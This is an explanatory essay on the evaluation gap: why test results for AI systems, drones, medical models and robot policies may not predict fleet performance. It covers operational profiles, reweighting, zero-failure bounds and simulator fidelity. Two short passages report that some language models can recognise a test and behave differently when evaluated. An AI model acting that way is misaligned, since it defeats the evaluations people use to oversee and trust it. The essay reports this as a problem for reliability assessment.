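# Whether tests of an AI system predict its behaviour in real missions, and how units of one family come to differ

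## From a test result to a claim about a fleet

Before an AI system goes into service, its developer or buyer usually gives it a set of tasks, counts how often it succeeds, and treats the count as a forecast of how it will do in use. The forecast extends beyond what was tested. Suppose a company builds a delivery drone that finds its landing spots with a learned vision system. One drone flies 500 test deliveries over a practice course and completes every one. The company then puts 200 drones of that type to work in several cities, at ten deliveries a day each, and tells its insurer that they are reliable. That claim extends the results of one machine on one course to 200 machines, in streets and weather that no tester chose, for as long as they stay in service.

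Even under the most favourable assumptions, 500 test flights without a failure do not rule out failures in service. Suppose each flight is an independent draw from the conditions that deliveries will bring, and the drone fails with probability p. The chance of 500 successes in a row is then (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 0.6 percent, but not lower ones. At that rate, the fleet's 2,000 deliveries a day would include about 12 failures. More test flights without a failure would lower the bound, but they would not make the practice course more like a city or show that the other 199 drones resemble the one tested.

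Policy writers call the general problem the "AI evaluation gap". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for its judgement that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

### Why a test score is an average

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers run a process in which a model learns a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrections when its output is wrong. For the drone, engineers would collect photographs of possible landing spots, and people would label each one safe or unsafe. The model starts with largely arbitrary numerical settings,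 called parameters. It predicts a label, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, the parameters encode whatever patterns separated safe from unsafe spots in those photographs, which might be the flatness of the ground but might also be the colour of dry concrete.

A vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task. An inspector cannot read them like lines of code, so testers rely mostly on watching what the model does with examples. The test results therefore depend heavily on where the examples come from. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) describes the common practice of training a model on part of one dataset and testing it on the rest. The two parts resemble each other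 because they share a source, but developers either don't know how they relate to the data the system will meet in operation or simply assume they are similar to it.

The same engineers sketch a possible specification of conditions, with 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. An example can use these as the conditions of the drone's deliveries, with an invented failure rate for each and a test course where it never rains.

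| Condition | Failure rate | Share of test flights | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 0.1% | 90% | 40% |
| Fine night | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Rainy day | 2% | none | 20% |
| Rainy night | 12% | none | 10% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **0.19%** | **1.94%** |

The drone is the same in the last two columns, but its failure rate is ten times higher in one than in the other. Both averages are correct. They differ because each weights the conditions by how often they occurred in its set of flights. A drone with these failure rates would also have nearly a 40 percent chance of completing 500 flights on the test course without a failure, so the perfect record in the opening example is not very surprising.

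### Terms

A *mission* is one episode of real use, such as a delivery for the drone, a patient case for a hospital's diagnostic software, or a task that someone hands to an AI agent (a program that carries out work in several steps). A *unit* is one fielded instance of a system, which can be a machine, one hospital's copy of a model, or an agent with its own memory. All the units that a maker sells or fields as the same system form a *family*, and a family in operation is a *fleet*. Units in a family are *nominally identical*, meaning that they share a name and a specification but may differ in software version, calibration or history.

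The *test distribution* is the distribution that test cases actually come from, and the third column of the table is an example. The *operational profile*, a term from software reliability engineering, is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that missions present. The fourth column is a crude example. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it meets in use. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure, because one of them more often enters inputs that trigger a fault. Similarly, a drone in a rainy city will fail more often than its twin in a dry one, even if both would behave the same way on any given flight. *Between-unit variation* refers only to the differences that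 remain when units face the same conditions.

All of this assumes an agreed definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence. The company's claim to its insurer included neither of the first two, so it is unclear whether a parcel on the neighbour's roof counts as a failure.

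Systems also differ in whether they keep learning. The developer of a *locked* system fixes its parameters before use, while the parameters of an *adaptive* system keep changing in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has a stricter definition. Under its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, a locked model must also return the same output each time it receives the same input. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they would not meet this definition even with fixed parameters. For questions about fleets, the looser definition is the useful one. The FDA described a further difficulty with regulating adaptive products in a 2019 discussion paper. After release, such a product may answer a given input differently from the version that the agency cleared. The Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction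 between "learned AI" and "learning AI", according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025).

Tests can also be divided into developmental and operational. *Developmental testing* checks a system against its specification, such as whether the drone's camera picks out a thin cable at thirty metres. *Operational testing* has representative users run the system on representative missions, in the surroundings where it will work. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally run these as separate phases, with an aircraft moving to operational testing once it passes developmental testing and going back if it then fails. The official definition of operational testing in *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs it, specifies a production-representative system, realistic combat conditions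 and typical military users. For the drone company, this would mean a machine from the ordinary production line, loaded by an ordinary dispatcher and sent to a real address.

A test's purpose matters as well as its setting. A tester who wants to find faults is right to pick hard and suspicious cases, but one who wants to know how often the system will fail needs cases in the proportions that occur in missions. In Zhao's example, a hundred faults that each surface once in 5,000 years together add 0.02 failures a year, whereas one fault that surfaces every five years adds 0.2. A system with a long list of faults can therefore be more reliable than one with a short list.

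### The five premises

To get from the test flights to the fleet, the company has to rely on five premises, whether or not it states them.

1. *Test conditions match mission conditions.* They may not: the testers fly on dry days, and customers order most when it rains.
2. *The system behaves in the test setting as it would in a mission.* A simulator can feed the drone cleaner images than its camera would, and a language model can recognise a test and act differently because of it.
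3. *The tested unit stands for the others.* The drone on the course may have a better-aligned camera than most of those that leave the factory.
4. *Units stay as they were at the time of the test.* Lenses get scratched, the company sends out software updates, and an adaptive system goes on learning.
5. *Unit failures are independent, so that anyone can compute fleet risk from unit risk.* One faulty map can bring down every drone that carries it.

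The first is the most familiar, and it is never wholly true in open environments. The National Academies committee says deployed models will certainly meet operational conditions absent from their training data. How much this matters depends on how common those conditions are and how badly the system handles them, so the weights in the table are as important as the failure rates.

The second premise is separate from the first, though the two are easy to confuse because a simulator is in a sense a different condition. The difference shows when testers reproduce the missions faithfully, with the right streets and rain, and the system still acts differently because of something about the test itself. For most of the history of engineering, this problem came from instruments and simulators. It can now also come from the system being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid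 Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the International AI Safety Report, notes that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

The third premise holds for the parameters of a locked model, as long as every unit carries the same copy, because copies of a program are exact. But drones also have cameras, mounts, batteries and software versions, and agents have memory and permissions, all of which can differ between units. Models that are trained separately may differ too. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, tells testers to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same inputs yield different models. A company that retrains its vision system for each new batch of drones therefore can't assume that every batch has the same model.

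Pan and colleagues make the fourth premise an explicit condition of any reliability claim. They hold that the evidence applies only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, and that a change to a prompt, a tool or a workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. They also reject the fifth premise for groups of agents that run on the same model, which will become common. Such agents tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong figure for the group's reliability.

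The 0.6 percent bound also assumes that the 500 test flights were independent. If the drone flew them all in one calm week over the same six rooftops, they carry less information than 500 independent flights would. Zhao makes the same point about 2,000 dependent observations.

A false premise can also make the conclusion too pessimistic. If the company had tested only on rainy nights, the fleet would do far better than the test drone did. This error is safer, but it may still lead the company to reject a usable product.

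### A shifted average and a spread between units

How well the test predicts the fleet depends on how far the fleet's average failure rate in operation is from the test result, and on how widely individual units vary around that average. Suppose the test drone had failed 10 of its 500 flights, a rate of 2 percent, and compare four possible fleets of 200 drones. Within each fleet, all the drones fly the same mix of missions.

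| Fleet | Failure rates of its drones | Fleet average | Distance from test result | Gap between best and worst drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all at 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | all at 6% | 6% | 4 points | 0 points |
| C | 190 at 1%, 10 at 21% | 2% | 0 points | 20 points |
| D | 190 at 5%, 10 at 25% | 6% | 4 points | 20 points |

Fleet B has a large shift and no spread. In fleet C, the average failure rate matches the test exactly, but no drone has the rate the testers measured. Anyone who depends on one of the ten bad drones loses about a fifth of their parcels. An insurer who pays per failed delivery would find A and C equally good, but a customer who depends on one drone would not.

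The two fleets also need different tests and remedies. The company can discover the problem in fleet B by flying just one drone under mission conditions. In fleet C, a drone picked at random is a good one 95 times in 100, and flying it more will only measure its 1 percent more precisely, so the company has to test more drones to find the bad ones. It can then recall those ten drones, whereas all 200 drones in fleet B need a better vision system.

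Drones' field records differ partly because the machines differ and partly by chance. If every drone in fleet A flew 500 missions, most would log between 4 and 16 failures even though the machines are identical. Some of that scatter is *within-unit variation*, which gusts and sensor noise would produce even if one drone repeated the same flight. A manager who sent the drone with 16 failures back to the factory and studied the one with 4 to learn why it failed less would be reacting to chance.

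Mismatched conditions and a misleading test setting mostly shift the fleet's average behaviour, since they tend to affect every unit in a similar way. An unrepresentative test unit is a sign that the units differ from one another. Change after the test can shift the average if all the units change together over time (diachronic change), or widen the differences between units at a given moment (synchronic variation) if they change in different ways.

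Dependence between failures can ground a whole fleet without changing each drone's chance of failure or the average number of failures. Suppose each of the company's 200 drones has a 1 percent chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about two drones break down each day, and the chance of losing twenty or more at once is below one in a trillion. If the breakdowns instead come from a faulty map update that arrives on one day in a hundred and stops every drone, the whole fleet is grounded three or four times a year, even though each drone's daily chance is still 1 percent, the daily average is still two, and no drone is worse than any other.

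## When a test distribution represents real missions

The premise that test conditions match mission conditions is a claim about weights. To work out how often a system will fail in use, list every condition that a mission can present. Take the probability of each, multiply it by 1 if the system fails in that condition and by 0 if it doesn't, and add up the results:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the operational profile, and F(x) is the 1 or 0. Zhao gives the formula in this form. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a continuous version for image classifiers, which replaces the sum with an integral over all possible images.

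F(x) is 1 or 0 only if x describes a condition completely, down to the last pixel of the camera image. Testers work with much coarser conditions, such as "fog", which covers many different flights. Some of those flights end in failure and others don't, so in practice testers replace F(x) with the failure rate for the whole group.

A test estimates the same sum with the test distribution in place of the operational profile. For example, a drone that inspects ships in a harbour might fail on 1 percent of its flights in clear air and 15 percent in fog. If its testers make 90 percent of their flights in clear air and 10 percent in fog, they will get a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. But if 60 percent of its missions in the harbour are in clear air and 40 percent are in fog, it will fail on 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 15% = 6.6% of them.

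The gap is 4.2 points because 30 percentage points of weight have moved from clear air to fog, where the failure rate is 14 points higher (0.30 × 14 = 4.2). A wrong mix therefore causes error only to the extent that the failure rate differs between conditions. If the drone flew as well in fog as in clear air, the change in mix would have caused no gap.

### Representative, broad, hard and large test sets

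A definition by a French working group with members from rail, aviation and car-parts companies fits this example. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) defines a sample as representative if it contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportions. The group wants test data for evaluating operational performance to contain operating conditions in the proportions expected in operation. It doesn't ask this of training data, which may contain far more take-offs and landings than a flight log because those are the difficult and critical moments.

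People often mistake some other virtue of a test set for representativeness. One is coverage, which only requires every condition to appear. A hundred flights in clear air and a hundred in fog cover both of the harbour's conditions, but their average failure rate of 8 percent would be wrong for the harbour. In programming, code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found a fairly poor correlation between code coverage and a test set's ability to expose faults. It also describes how coverage levels off as random tests accumulate. After that, more tests of the same kind will run little new code, but the tester still doesn't know how often missions will reach the faulty part.

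Difficulty is another good quality in a test that has little to do with how representative it is. If the drone's testers flew only in fog, the test would be harder, but its estimate of 15 percent would be further from the truth than the easy test's 2.4 percent.

Running more tests doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix either. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises Pentagon evaluators that more samples reduce the random scatter of an estimate, but a poorly chosen mix leaves a bias whose direction the evaluator may not know. A million flights in the 90/10 mix would give an estimate of the drone's failure rate within about 0.03 percentage points of 2.4 percent, but that estimate would still be wrong by more than four points.

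### Looking for faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao distinguishes *debug testing*, which deliberately hunts for faults using hard or unusual cases, from *acceptance testing*, which treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Debug testing is like a driving lesson, where the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while acceptance testing is like a driving test, where the examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. A learner's mistakes while practising a hard manoeuvre, such as reversing round a corner, are not a sound basis for estimating their accident rate.

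Zhao used faults that surface once in 5,000 years to show that software can have many faults and still be highly reliable. The figure comes from E. N. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, published in an IBM journal in 1984. About a third of the faults observed in those products belonged to a class that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years on average. Zhao's calculations of the effect of removing these faults are illustrations based on that finding, not measurements by Adams.

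Such faults can occur regularly across a fleet. If 5,000 installations run the same program, a fault that each would meet once in 5,000 years will occur somewhere about once a year. It hardly affects reliability for any one owner, but the maker will keep hearing about it. The fault matters a great deal if it causes a death rather than a dropped parcel.

Debug testing is also less useful for neural networks than for ordinary programs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, point out that developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong, and that a single wrong answer hardly helps them repair it, since there is no faulty line to correct. They prefer to test the network on data from where it will be used. Their example is a hospital that wants to buy a foreign-trained model for classifying MRI scans as benign or malignant. The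 hospital can collect plenty of scans from its own patients and machines, but labelling each one correctly may require a biopsy.

Their method reduces the number of biopsies needed. It uses the activity in the network's last hidden layer to describe each unlabelled scan, picks a small set of scans whose spread of activity matches that of the whole collection, and has experts label only those. In experiments on several image classifiers, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They also tried the simpler approach of grouping the inputs by how confident the model was in each answer. That worked very well when the model suited the new setting and drastically worse when it didn't, because the confidence scores were then unreliable too. A hospital runs this kind of test because it doesn't know whether the model suits it, so it can't rely on the simpler approach.

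Zhao considers public benchmarks for language models closer to debug testing, since many consist of curated, difficult tasks. They are therefore useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but a benchmark score is evidence about reliability only if someone can connect the benchmark's tasks to those of particular users.

### Reweighting a test to match missions

Testers who have used the wrong mix of conditions can correct the average afterwards if they recorded the condition of each flight. Say the drone made 1,000 test flights, with 9 failures in 900 clear flights and 15 failures in 100 foggy ones. Clear air makes up 60 percent of missions but 90 percent of tests, so each clear flight should count as 0.6/0.9, or two thirds of a flight, and each foggy flight as 0.4/0.1, or four flights. The 9 clear failures then count as 6 and the 15 foggy ones as 60, which gives 66 failures in 1,000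 flights, the 6.6 percent failure rate that missions will have.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now rests on 100 foggy flights. Its 95 percent margin of error is about 2.8 points. With 600 clear and 400 foggy flights, the same mix as in the harbour, the margin would have been about 1.5 points. With 300 clear and 700 foggy flights it would have been about 1.3, which is better than the representative mix. So even a tester who only wants an accurate failure rate may do well to test the troublesome condition more often than it occurs and then give those results less weight. This method is called importance sampling, and it lets testers use one set of tests for both debugging and acceptance. Zhao adds that testers must be able to justify the probability with which they picked each case, and should look out for extreme weights, which let a few results dominate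 the answer.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues applied this weighting to four language models, all since superseded. Two of their tests measured reading. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55.2 percent of the RACE-H questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions in an imagined user's workload. They calculated ranges of plausible reliability, but simple weighted averages of the scores are enough to show the effect of changing the mix.

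| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, correct answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models score nearly the same when most questions come from BoolQ, but are 26 points apart when most come from RACE-H. The mix matters more to anyone who needs several right answers in a row. If each question goes to a fresh chat, so that the answers are independent, GPT-4o has about a 26 percent chance of getting ten in a row right with mostly BoolQ questions and about a 0.5 percent chance with mostly RACE-H questions.

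Nobody measured these mixes. The middle one reflects the sizes of the two datasets, and the other two show the effect of changing the mix. GPT-4o's score of 55.2 percent also looks odd. The paper's table gives the smaller GPT-4o-mini 82 percent on the same test, but its commentary on the plots ranks GPT-4o higher. The example shows how a reliability figure depends on the assumed task mix, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o was bad at reading.

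A wrong mix can also be harmless. The same researchers ran a simulation in which they set the true reliability at 58.6 percent. With small samples, a basic estimator was off by 1.3 percentage points using weights taken from dataset sizes and by 0.8 points using the true weights. With ten times as much data, the wrong weights gave a slightly closer estimate than the true ones. The two sets of weights evidently produced almost the same average in that setup, so sampling error mattered more than the choice of weights.

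### Conditions that nobody tested

Reweighting needs at least some results from every condition. As Zhao puts it, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions." Suppose the harbour has clear air on 57 percent of missions, fog on 38 percent and snow on 5 percent, and the drone has never flown in snow. Clear air and fog together contribute 0.57 × 1% + 0.38 × 15% = 6.27% to the failure rate. Snow contributes 5 percent times an unknown rate between 0 and 100 percent, so the drone will fail on between 6.27 and 11.27 percent of missions. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because the weight for snow would be 5 percent divided by zero.

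Leaving snow out and rescaling the other two shares to add up to 100 percent gives 6.6 percent again. This assumes that the drone fails in snow exactly as often as it does on average elsewhere, and there is no evidence for that.

Testers also cannot safely rely on a system's own estimate of how well it would do. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reports that the program performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, viewing from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence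 was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The story is often cited, but it is one officer's spoken account, without published data. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the failure, and Simpson gave no figure for the earlier good performance. The 90 percent was the program's confidence during the failure, although the headline makes it sound like an expected success rate. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One had described a test. The program is also old for the field. Still, its overconfidence fits what Li and colleagues found when they grouped inputs by confidence.

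Developers cannot always collect the missing data. Defense One notes that a car company can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but armed forces may have many overhead images of a foreign missile and few from any other angle. Developers then turn to artificial images and have to ask whether a system treats these like real ones.

Tests can also miss variation within a condition that the testers believe they have covered. The drone's 15 percent failure rate in fog was measured in the fog on the test range. If that was thin morning mist and the harbour gets dense sea fog, multiplying that rate by the right share of foggy missions will still give the wrong answer. Cappi and colleagues illustrate this with a set of pictures in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outdoors against a green background. A tester could match the real proportions of cats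 and dogs and still not learn how the system handles cats outdoors.

This problem also affects language models, because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is the largest difference they reported, not a typical one, and it doesn't show how often real users choose formats that lower accuracy. But it means that one tidy prompt per task is a poor sample of what users will type.

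### What a run without failures shows

Testers of a good system may see no failures at all, as with the 500 test deliveries that ruled out failure rates above about 0.6 percent. After n independent, representative trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 percent for 300 trials and 0.01 percent for 30,000. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The bound comes from setting the chance of a perfect record, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate p, which gives very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Safety engineers used this sort of argument long before machine learning became common. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), the functional-safety standard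 IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing as a direct way to estimate the probability that software fails when called upon.

The 1 percent bound applies to missions only if the test flights are representative of them. If the drone completes 300 flights in clear air without a failure, the bound applies to clear air only. In a harbour with fog on 40 percent of missions, and no test flights in fog, the upper bound for missions would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100% = 40.6%, because the tests don't rule out failure on every mission in fog.

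The rule also helps testers decide what to test next. Sixty flights in snow without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate in snow from 100 percent to about 5 percent. Since snow makes up a twentieth of missions, it would then add at most about 0.25 points to the drone's overall failure rate. If the rates for clear air and fog were exact, the overall rate would lie between 6.27 and 6.52 percent, instead of between 6.27 and 11.27. Thousands more flights in clear air would not narrow that range.

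When failures occur, the tester should still judge the system by the upper bound, not the best estimate. Zhao imagines a customer-support chatbot that its owner will accept only if serious failures affect fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations. The estimated rate from tests is 1.8 percent, with an upper bound of 2.9 percent. The owner should not accept the chatbot on this evidence. It may well be good enough, and more representative tests could show whether it is.

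### Estimating the profile from records

A tester has to know the mission mix before reweighting, and the obvious source is a record of past use. The harbour's operator can consult a flight log and the local weather records. The owner of a support chatbot can count old conversations by topic and language. This takes much less work than testing because, as Dong and colleagues point out, nobody has to label the data by hand.

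A new product has no log, so Dong and colleagues suggest starting with data from similar earlier products, which experts can rescale and simulations can supplement. The developer's own dataset may be a poor substitute. Developers who don't yet know how people will use a product often collect similar amounts of data for every category so that the model learns them all.

Counting doesn't work for raw images, since the same image almost never occurs twice. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues took colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, each made up of nearly 200,000 numbers, and used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers. They then estimated how often different combinations of the eight occur. This is workable, but it relies on the compression to keep whatever affects failure. For example, the profile will miss murky water if the eight numbers don't reflect it.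 Dong and colleagues say it is still difficult to learn an accurate profile from sparse data in a space with so many dimensions.

Even perfectly kept records omit some rare conditions by chance. A condition that occurs in one mission in a thousand has about a 61 percent chance of never appearing in a log of 500 missions. One such condition hardly affects the average, but there may be many. If there are a hundred, they make up a tenth of all missions, and about 61 of them will probably be missing from the log. About 6 percent of future missions would then take place in conditions that the log doesn't include.

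Other gaps are systematic. If pilots have always kept the drones on the ground in bad weather, the log will contain no bad-weather missions, however common such weather is in the harbour. For language models, Zhao mentions privacy rules, user groups with few records, and feedback that only some users give as sources of such gaps. The remedies are to collect extra data on rare but serious situations, while recording how much they have been oversampled, and to supplement the data on small groups with data from similar, larger ones. Zhao also sensibly proposes checking whether a profile helps to predict later failures.

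Even a good profile goes out of date. A new shipping route, for example, can suddenly change the harbour's traffic. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the profile continuously from incoming data and using a method to detect sudden changes.

### When nobody can know the profile

This approach depends on knowing the distribution of real missions, which may be impossible for many systems. The harbour's climate indicates what weather the drone will meet, but there is no similar guide to what users will ask a general-purpose chatbot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory concedes that in defence work the true distribution is often unknown, and that the bias from estimating it badly is hard to quantify. The problem is worse when somebody wants the system to fail. Zhao notes that attackers adapt their inputs to the defences, so the risk they create need not follow any profile. A smuggler who learns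 that the harbour drone does badly in fog will wait for fog, which makes 15 percent a better guide than 6.6 percent.

One response is to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. Engineers call the permitted range of conditions the *operational design domain*, and Cappi and colleagues want developers to define it and to trace both training and test data back to it. If the operator grounds the drone whenever it snows, the remaining missions are 60 percent clear and 40 percent foggy, and the failure rate is 6.6 percent with no unknown part. However, one mission in twenty is lost, and somebody or something has to recognise snow. If one snowy mission in ten slips through, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 6.6 to 7.1 percent, which is still much narrower than the original range. Unlike a profile, a domain doesn't include how often each condition occurs, so an operator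 who knows only that the drone may fly in clear air and fog can conclude only that it will fail on between 1 and 15 percent of missions.

Another reply is to use a range of profiles. If the harbour master is sure that fog affects between 20 and 50 percent of missions, and there is no snow, the drone's failure rate must lie between 3.8 and 8 percent. A buyer who can tolerate 10 percent can accept the drone, and one who can tolerate only 3 percent can reject it, without knowing more about the weather. Only a buyer whose limit falls inside the range needs a better profile. Where even a range is hard to defend, the tester can follow MIT Lincoln Laboratory's suggestion to measure performance separately in each condition. Users can then apply their own weights, and those who face an opponent can look at the worst condition.

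The remaining reply is to make conservative claims. The simplest kind counts every mission in an untested condition as a failure, which gives 11.27 percent for the drone with 5 percent snow. Statisticians have developed subtler methods, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only prior beliefs they can defend, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many probability distributions fit such a belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system once the test results are in. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend the method to cases where the assessor doubts that the tests were independent.

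*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with imperfect records of failures. If a record shows two failures but not which kind they were, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and reports the lowest. The drawback of this caution is that, in one of the paper's cases, the lowest confidence stays at zero no matter how many failure-free results follow.

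These Bayesian methods guard against overconfidence about the system, the independence of the tests or the accuracy of the records, but they don't correct a test with the wrong mix of demands. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* still assumes that demands arrive at random according to an operational profile. The assessor can only handle unknown conditions crudely, by counting them as failures.

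How much untested conditions matter depends on the reliability the buyer needs. A buyer who can accept failures on 12 percent of missions can accept the harbour drone with no test flights in snow. But if every mission in an untested condition counts as a failure, a buyer who needs a failure rate below 0.1 percent needs tests that cover the conditions of more than 99.9 percent of missions. By the 3/n rule, showing that coverage with 95 percent confidence would take a record of about 3,000 representative missions, none of them in an untested condition.

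## How simulators and recognisable tests can change behaviour

The testers of the harbour drone can get the mix of conditions exactly right and still get the wrong failure rate. Suppose 40 percent of their test flights are in fog, as in the operational profile, but they run all the flights in a simulator that draws fog as an even grey haze. If the drone's vision system picks out a ship's hull more easily through that haze than through real fog, their estimate of the failure rate will be too low. A language model may likewise answer differently if a detail in a request reveals that a tester sent it.

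### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator works in short steps of simulated time. In each step, it computes what the system's sensors would pick up, sends this to the system, receives a command, and calculates how everything in the scene moves as a result. Each of these calculations is simpler than the physical process it replaces.

Simulated camera images may lack glare, motion blur or dirt on the lens. Contact is hard to compute because a gripper's hold on a wet bottle depends on friction and on small details of both surfaces. Simulated people and vehicles often follow a script, so a simulated boat may never do anything its programmers didn't think of. Delay is easy to leave out. If a drone flies at ten metres a second, and a real command takes a tenth of a second longer than a simulated one to reach the motors, the drone travels an extra metre before it responds.

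A robot simulator can look realistic while leaving out much of the physics. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) film a robot's table with a hand-held camera and turn the video into a three-dimensional scene that looks much like the real one. But the simulated physics covers only the robot arm, the objects it can move and a flat surface. The rest of the scene is only visual. The method also assumes that nothing else on the table moves and that objects are rigid, which is reasonable for wooden blocks but not for towels.

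A stand-in can be a physical device as well as a program. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) use *fidelity* to mean how accurately a model or test captures a system and its surroundings. In their example of software that tracks vehicles from the air, the low-fidelity test uses a cheap drone with a poor camera, and the high-fidelity test uses a better drone.

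### Ranking systems and predicting failure rates

Robotics researchers validate a simulator by running the same trained programs in it and on a real robot, with matching starting positions and the same definition of success. Each program, called a *policy*, turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. *PolaRiS* (2025) used six pairs of real and simulated scenes and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene.

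Such studies usually report correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if the simulator puts the policies in the same order as the real robot, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 if the simulated scores, plotted against the real ones, lie on a rising straight line. Both correlations can be 1 even when the simulator gives the wrong success rates, as in this invented example.

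| Policy | Success on the real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 25% |

Both correlations are exactly 1 for both simulators, so a developer could use either one to pick the best of the three policies. But a buyer who wants to know how often policy A fails would get 20 percent from one simulator and 55 percent from the other, when the true figure is 10 percent.

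Sato and colleagues found a milder version of this. They compared three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Their simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but in five of the six comparisons its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. With only 15 real trials per policy and task, one trial changes the real success rate by nearly 7 points, so the size of each gap is uncertain, although all five are in the same direction. Ranking three policies is also an easy test, and the researchers had included one of them to widen the range of performance, which makes ranking easier.

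*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a stronger result with a simulator that uses a neural network to predict what would happen as a robot acts. Across eight policies, the simulator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard based on real robots, and the agreement improved as the number of trials grew. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations on four tasks, despite a bias in its simulator's scores. It reasonably concludes only that a policy that does much better in the simulator will probably do better in reality too.

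The results are worse in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares three existing simulators. The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. They also varied the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself. The table gives the rank correlation between results in each simulator and on the real robot.

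| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

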